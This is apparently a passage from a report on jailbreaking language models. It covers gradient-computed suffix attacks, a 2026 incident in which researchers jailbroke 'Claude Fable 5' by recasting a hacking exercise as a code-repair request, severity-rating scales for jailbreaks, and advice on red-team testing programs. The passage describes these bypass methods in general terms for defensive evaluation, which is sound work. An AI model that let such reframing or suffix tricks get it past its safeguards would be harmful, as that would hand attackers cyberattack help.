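The 2025 GCG study of a commercial malware detector shows that a gradient test can stand in for attackers who never compute a gradient. A malicious file has to run, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone or read well, so meaningless bytes don't weaken the attack. The study's other attacker makes random changes of the same kinds that GCG searches through, so a detector that resists GCG has probably become harder for both to evade. A gradient test can't stand in for people who jailbreak chatbots, because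 they look for stories rather than the strings GCG searches for, and resistance to one is little evidence of resistance to the other.

At the $250 assumed earlier, a new suffix costs far less than $14,200 spent on public techniques without a result. An intelligence agency that wanted help from one of the two models that resisted those techniques would have reason to try computed attacks. The attacks might still fail, since even the best fully automatic suffixes mostly failed on the older GPT-4o.

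### How the industry rates a jailbreak

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak's importance. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the dispute. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then withdrew it from the public altogether.

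The jailbreak was human-written and very simple. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon's researchers reworded a hacking exercise as a request for ordinary code repair. Less capable models, including the open Kimi K2.7, reportedly found the same security flaws. Fable 5 stayed offline for three weeks. Techzine called the bypass minor but admitted that it knew few of the specifics.

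Outside researchers have run into the same disagreement. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to reports from FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute how severe the findings are and decide alone when to fix them.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It adds up scores on four points: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can find it. The draft also separates skill at hacking from skill at prompting, because a jailbreak may take great prompting skill to reproduce but yield something only a beginner at hacking would want, or the reverse.

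If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it scores zero and isn't assessed further. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then would have scored high, on the assumption that no other tool could have done so. Finding it today would score zero, since every scanner detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released its own version in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found the two strikingly similar. The Forum uses four scores from 0 to 3 and gives the most weight to capability gain, which limits how high or low the final rating can go. Skill, cost and ease of spread all count:

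- Ease of deployment is 0 if an expert has to steer the model throughout, and 3 if a beginner can start an automated attack with little effort.
- Ease of discovery is 0 if finding the jailbreak takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

The next table roughly compares the methods people have used since 2023, based on these descriptions. Its scores are illustrative, do not come from the Forum, and assume that each jailbreak still works.

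| Jailbreak | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Persona posted on a forum | 3 | 3 |
| Suffix printed in a newspaper | 3 | 3 |
| New suffix computed on open models | 3 | 1 |
| Conversation that an expert has to steer | 0 | 2 |

A published persona and a published suffix rightly score the same, since users can simply copy either one. But the scores don't measure the risk of losing an account or how easily users could repair a blocked persona, which was one of the persona's main advantages in 2023. They also don't separately measure how often an attack works on other models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival scale from an AI bug bounty program, does count how many models and companies a technique affects.

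The expert's conversation scores 0 for deployment, although people used such conversations to break all four defenses in the Scale AI study. A score of 0 is reasonable for predicting how many people will use a jailbreak, but misleading for assessing a state-backed group that employs experts. The Forum's scale can correct for this only through the capability scores.

Because the scale puts capability gain first, the Fable 5 jailbreak would rate at the bottom if other models really could find the same flaws, even though it is about as easy to find and use as a jailbreak can be. This seems correct as a measure of added harm. But the rating depends on who decides what other models can do, and AI companies would rather report a low rating than a high one. As open models improve, the same jailbreak will get a lower score even if attackers do as much damage with it as before.

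The Forum's scale covers only hacking. Kumari reports that the scale will be tested on different jailbreaks and that the Forum is taking comments until December 21. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the scale until then. Kumari also cites Microsoft's different view that people should judge an incident by what happened, such as unauthorized access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

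### A test program that follows both positions

Threat modeling starts with listing the attackers and giving each a budget in dollars, hours, messages and accounts. One might be an amateur with copied prompts, another a criminal who buys account keys at $4 each, and another a paid team that knows how the filters work. If the weights are public or could be stolen, the list should also include an attacker who has them.

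A threat model should start with the easiest attacks. Anyone can copy a documented technique, so a model that fails against one needs fixing before the developer pays for more elaborate testing. FAR.AI's test uses documented techniques, and the minimum standard it published with the test consists of defenses that other developers already use in their products.

Next, the developer should test the model against people and language models that know the defense. Both should be able to hold conversations, rewrite failed prompts and change tactics, as Scale AI's testers did, and both should get the same resources for a fair comparison. The developer should record how the success rate rises as attackers use more resources, because a single rate doesn't distinguish a model that can be broken in ten minutes from one that takes a week.

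Testing programs should use gradient searches where they can find attacks that other methods would miss, mainly on image inputs, fixed filters and models with public weights. Before trusting a gradient search's low success rate, testers should lengthen the suffix, try random changes, and run a few old jailbreak templates against the same model. If any of these does better, the gradient search has failed, and its low success rate can't be used to judge the defense.

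Every stage also needs a count of the legitimate requests the model refused, since a chatbot that refuses everything would pass all the attack tests. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, the range of possibly harmless requests that its filters block, and said this would stop more legitimate work.

Tests also go stale when developers train on them. The security company Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason and takes its attacks from public competitions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt, in one message or several, gets help with chemical weapons. For models it measured in November 2026, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon:

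$$1-(1-0.014)^{50} \approx 51\% \qquad 1-(1-0.057)^{12} \approx 51\%$$

Jailbreak attempts are seldom independent. Suffixes kept failing on the same GPT-4o requests, for example, and a person who reads each refusal may do better with every try. A developer therefore can't calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for a single attempt. Testers have to keep trying until they succeed or their budget runs out, and publish how much of it they used.
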